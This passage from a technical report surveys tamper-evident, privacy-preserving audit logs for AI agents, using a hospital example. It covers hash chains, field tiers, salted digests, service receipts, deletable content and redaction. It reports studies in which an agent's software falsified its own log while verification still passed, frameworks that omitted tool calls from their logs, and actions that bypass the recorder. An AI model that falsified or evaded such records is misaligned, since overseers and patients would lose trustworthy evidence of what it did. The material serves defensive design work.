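Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these defences by tampering with a simulated log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry because no later entry links back to it. A combined digest for each batch of 100 entries revealed those changes too. Only an outside anchor revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and shows them to different people.

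The paper uses a public blockchain as its anchor, which strangers can check without agreeing on whom to trust. It estimates the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network, but finds that an internal audit needs only a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite. A hospital could probably do almost as well by sending each day's last digest to its outside auditor.

An intact hash chain can contain false entries. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that an anchored digest can support proof that a record existed and has not changed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's software, then made the software falsify its own record as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and the chain passed verification in all 28.

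Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. One widely used program, run as released, left some of the model's tool calls out of its log in 19 of 28 runs. Comparing the agent's own log with a second log kept outside its software exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. But the second log contained the full messages, so a hospital that copied this design would be storing the charts again.

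### Sorting the fields before anything reaches the log

Hash chains create a privacy problem of their own, because nobody can delete an entry that names a patient without breaking the chain. Oswal deals with this by keeping the name out of the entry. His system checks an agent's actions against an organisation's rules before they happen, and it sorts every field of every type of action into one of three tiers:

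| Tier | Which fields | What leaves the agent's software |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A rule may need the value, and it identifies nobody | The raw value |
| Derived | A rule needs part of the value, but the whole would identify someone | A less revealing version, called a projection |
| Payload | No rule needs the value | Nothing, though the value still affects the digest |

Sorting whole actions into secret and not secret would not work. The system needs to see an email's recipients to enforce a rule about them, but it should keep the subject line out of a permanent log.

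Before the software removes anything, it computes a digest of all the original fields:

parameter digest = SHA-256(canonical form of all parameters)

Computing the digest before reducing the fields lets an organisation change its disclosure rules later without breaking old entries. Because the digest covers the originals, an auditor who has the original email can check it without knowing how anyone classified its subject line. If the digest covered only the reduced fields, the auditor would also need to know which rules applied on the day. Oswal added the tiers to a system that already had a long chain, and the old entries remained valid. However, changing the rules doesn't remove information that old entries already disclose.

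Applied to the email that the officer approved, the method would give this, with invented details:

| Field | Raw value | Tier | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | labels@drugsupplier.example | Derived | drugsupplier.example |
| Subject | Question about batch 4471 | Payload | Nothing |
| Body | The question about the label | Payload | Nothing |
| Size of the body | 412 bytes | Policy | 412 |
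| Attachments | One photograph of the label | Derived | 1 |

The log would also keep the officer's name, the decision, the times of approval and sending, and the digest of all five raw fields. An auditor can still check that the officer approved this exact recipient, because the digest covers the full address and the mail server has a copy of the email.

In Oswal's example, the parameters include the size of an email's body but not its text, so the digest would not prove the email's wording. The hospital's approval rule concerns the exact text, so the hospital would need to add the body to the fields that go into the digest.

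The rejected draft would get a similar entry, with the same domain and number of attachments but a different digest and a size of, say, 431 bytes. The patient's name would not appear, but if the agent removed only the words "for Margaret Ellis" and the space before them, the 19-byte difference in size would reveal the length of what it removed.

### What the projections still reveal

Oswal lists similar leaks in his own projections. The domain hides a person's name but can nearly identify a very small organisation, and a long series of domains shows whom a company writes to. The name of an outside service may also be sensitive, because a call to a specialist medical service suggests what is wrong with the patient. He has no remedy for that, since a rule about which services an agent may use can't work without the service's name. The projection that reveals least gives only the answer to a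 yes-or-no question, such as whether a payee is on an approved list.

He also reports a projection that failed to remove record identifiers from file locations. It replaced any part that consisted only of digits or matched a standard identifier format, so it left "patient-record-778812" untouched because that name mixes letters and digits. A test caught the mistake by searching the whole output for the number, not just the field where it was expected.

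Oswal solved this by dropping the last part of every file location rather than trying to clean it. Operators can therefore no longer write rules about file names or types, only about folders. This seems a good trade for a hospital, where staff may well name a file after a patient.

The tiers can also be misconfigured without anyone noticing. If an administrator moved the subject line from the payload tier to the policy tier, the agent's software would start disclosing the subject line of every email. The change would not make the system refuse any action, so nothing would signal it. Oswal's safeguard lets each deployer limit what its own software will ever disclose, but it is off by default.

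### The trust left in the agent's own software

Only the software next to the agent, which Oswal calls the client, has access to the raw fields, so only the client can compute the digest. If the client computed the digest of a different email, the server that records the digest could not detect the substitution. The server does prevent some other false statements by the client. It determines for itself which definition governed the action, and it compares a digest of the client's tier table with a digest of its own table to detect a client that applied different disclosure rules.

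Oswal argues that a customer who forged a digest would be forging evidence about itself. That should reassure a hospital worried about its software vendor, but much less so a patient suing the hospital. The patient's lawyer would need the mail server's copy of the email, or better, the supplier's, to check that the digest matches what was actually sent.

### How to guess what a digest stands for

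Trying every possible number defeats the digests of seven-digit record numbers, and an extra digit hardly helps. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer that tests a billion guesses a second can try all of them in a tenth of a second:

10⁸ ÷ 10⁹ per second = 0.1 seconds

A deliberately slow digest function would help only a little. If each guess took a millisecond, one machine would still finish the search in about 28 hours.

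Longer text is also unsafe if the attacker knows most of it. The supplier has the final version of the hospital's email, so if it also got the log, it could try different names in the text until the digest matched the rejected draft's. Five thousand first names and 100,000 surnames make 500 million combinations, and the difference of 19 bytes would rule out most of them. The supplier would also have to guess the wording around the name, but that adds far less work than a hospital might expect. Oswal's published formula does not protect against this kind of guessing.

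The remedy is to add a long random value before computing the digest:

d = H(r ‖ x)

Here x is the original data and r is a secret value that the software generates for that entry alone. If r has 128 random bits, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even an attacker who had guessed the record number correctly would need about 10²² years to try them all at a billion guesses a second. Gopalakrishna uses a different mathematical construction, but also adds a random value so that nobody can find the hidden number by trying candidates.

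Engineers often call such a value a salt, which can mislead because many systems store the salt next to the digest, where it only prevents attackers from using precomputed tables of digests. For a log of record numbers, the hospital has to keep r secret, in a separate store with its own access controls. If several logs need to match, as in Zhao's example, the software also has to give each system the same value for the same email.

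The hospital destroys r to erase the link between an entry and a patient. The entry and its digest stay in the log, so the chain remains intact, but nobody can still test guesses against the digest. This works only if every copy of r, including those in backups, is gone and no other record reveals the same information. Destroying r doesn't by itself settle whether the law still treats the entry as personal data.

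If the hospital destroys r and later finds the original email, it can no longer use the digest as evidence that the officer approved that text. A litigation hold on an email therefore has to cover its random value as well. The hospital should use a separate random value for each entry so that it can erase one patient's entry without making the rest of the log useless.

*Mandato* (2026) describes a chained log that replaces each sensitive value with its own digest, so that an operator can later disclose one value and keep the others private. A hospital could then show an auditor a dose without revealing the diagnosis. Hashing values separately makes it more important to include a random value in each digest, because a dose or a date is much easier to guess than a whole email.

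### Receipts from the service that the agent called

The designs so far rely on the deployer or its software to write the entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) instead has the service that receives the agent's call write it. In the paper's protocol, Sello, the service signs a receipt for the call, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that outside witnesses help protect against changes. The receipt contains digests of the input and output, the type of action, the result and the time.

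A valid receipt is good evidence that the service handled a particular request, because neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's signing key. For the supplier email, a receipt from the supplier's mail server would be more convincing than one from the hospital's server, which a patient's lawyer would not regard as independent.

Receipts can't reveal an action that involved no participating service, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. The log can also return an incomplete set of receipts. If it holds 20 and returns 10, all 10 will pass every check. Figuera suggests submitting receipts to several logs or downloading a whole log and searching it, but his first version does not guarantee that owners get every receipt.

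The public log still shows which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same authorisation. An owner who loses the decryption key loses access to all past receipts, which is a hazard if they need the evidence. However, deliberately destroying the key would also be the only practical way to erase what the receipts contain.

### Chains that survive the deletion of content

A hospital can store content outside the log's hash chain and put only a digest of it in the chained entry. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) does this with a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls. Each chained row covers the decision and a digest of the content, while the encrypted content is stored in separate columns. When the retention period ends, the software blanks those columns, keeps the row and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still verifies because its digests were not computed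 from the encrypted text.

An auditor can confirm that the gateway made a particular decision and that nobody has edited its log entry. If someone with full control of the log rewrote all of it, only an anchor stored outside the system would reveal the change. The gateway also records nothing when an agent uses a built-in tool that bypasses it. It checks only who is asking and whether a rule allows the action, so its log can't show whether an allowed action was sensible.

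Someone may still be able to recover a short message after its content is blanked, though Kodathala says blanking makes the content unrecoverable. He describes the message digest as plain SHA-256 and mentions no random value, so an attacker could hash likely messages and look for a match. Blanking a column in the live database also leaves any backup copy in place.

Encrypting the content and later destroying the key avoids the backup problem, because a backup of encrypted text is unreadable without the key. In the *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own encryption key so that an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand. The software calculates these keys in two steps, first deriving a key for each batch from a master secret, and then a key for each entry from the batch key:

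- batch key = F(master secret, batch number)
- entry key = F(batch key, entry number)

This saves the operator from storing thousands of keys, but it complicates erasure. If the hospital deletes one entry's key, anyone with the batch key can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that erasure therefore requires destroying or replacing the batch key material. The same reasoning applies to the master secret, because anyone who has it can recompute the batch key.

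Destroying a batch key makes up to 100 entries unreadable, and some may concern other patients or be under a litigation hold. A hospital that expects individual deletion requests would do better to generate an unrelated random key for each patient or each run. It would still need random values in its digests, because the chain keeps a digest of each entry's original content after the key is destroyed.

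The chain in this design proves that recorded entries have not changed since the last anchor. It can't reveal an action that bypassed the recorder, and an attacker who has taken over the machine can write false new entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues also leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it, so an investigator would see what the agent proposed and did but not why.

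### Signed statements about what someone removed

Sometimes the hospital has to hand over a log with parts removed, and the recipient wants to know that nothing else has changed. Redactable signatures, an older technique that Oswal discusses, let the holder remove parts of a signed document and still have the rest verified. One simple method is to sign a list of digests, one for each section. The holder can then withhold a section and supply only its digest. Each digest must include a random value, because otherwise the recipient could guess a short section and check the guess against the digest.

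Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, adds a signed report of the redaction. His software searches an agent's record for secrets such as access keys, removes them, and records where it found each one and how it removed it. An auditor can confirm, without seeing the secrets, that the report is unchanged. As he points out, the signature doesn't prove that the search found every secret. A secret in a format the software can't detect stays in the record, and the report's signature is still valid.

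His tests show why such a report needs careful reading. He withdrew an earlier claim of perfect detection after discovering that its test cases contained no secrets. In a new test with 14 types of planted access key, the scanner removed all 14 in every run. It also destroyed three of nine harmless items, including two digests, because they looked like keys. A scanner with this fault could destroy the digests that make a log useful as evidence. After he repaired the rules, all nine items survived, but the scanner could no longer recognise one older type of key. None of these tests involved patients' names or medical histories.

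NovaFabric's signature can't rule out missing or false entries. An early version left three kinds of event, including human approvals, out of every record without reporting an error. Anyone who controls the signing key can also sign a false record, and later checks won't detect it. The system also doesn't try to capture the model's internal reasoning.

### Proving a fact about a hidden value

An auditor may only need to know whether a value meets a condition. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove this without revealing the value. Gopalakrishna built a system in which an agent proves that a customer's order is below a limit while keeping the amount private. A hospital could use the same method to prove that a dose was below the maximum without revealing the dose.

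Such a proof guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the number came from the right source. If the software read the wrong dose from the chart, it could still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna proposes to combine the proof with evidence from secure hardware that a particular program read the value, but he has tested this only with a simulated authority. The method also works far better for limits and lists than for rules about meaning. Surapani and colleagues add that no standard yet exists for combining such proofs when authority passes through several agents, which is when an outside auditor would most want them.

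### What the developers measured and what anyone uses

Performance is unlikely to be an obstacle, since all of these designs add far less time than a model needs to respond:

| Design | Measured result | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Oswal, field tiers | 8 of 19 fields in a sample set of rules never leave in raw form | Running in a few private pilots |
| Figuera, service receipts | 467 bytes per receipt; 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to verify | Working test version; no service had adopted it by May 2026 |
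| Kodathala, deletable content | At most 0.03 milliseconds per decision; all 58 software tests passed | Open-source implementation, tested with a real agent program |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, encrypted content | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry | Research prototype |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili, signed redaction | Average record of 76 kilobytes per run | Open source, which he calls experimental |
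| Gopalakrishna, zero-knowledge proofs | 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 to verify; 608 bytes | Research prototype |

The developers measured their own systems, mostly on artificial tasks. Figuera used a simulated public log, so his timings exclude network delay. Nobody has yet shown that a court, a regulator or a hospital's auditor reached a better decision with one of these logs.

The underlying methods are much better established. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that Certificate Transparency uses tree-shaped logs of digests across the internet, and that Amazon's CloudTrail service signs digests of its log files. A hospital could therefore build a modest version now from ordinary components such as a chained minimal record, secret random values and an outside copy of the latest digest.

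### When the original document is gone

Suppose the hospital deletes the full transcript of the medication review after 30 days but keeps its digest and random value. If a patient's lawyer later asks about the pharmacist's remark on the label, and the AI provider still has an exact copy, the hospital can prove that the copy matches the original. If nobody has a copy, the hospital can prove only that it once had some document, and no expert can recover the remark from the digest.
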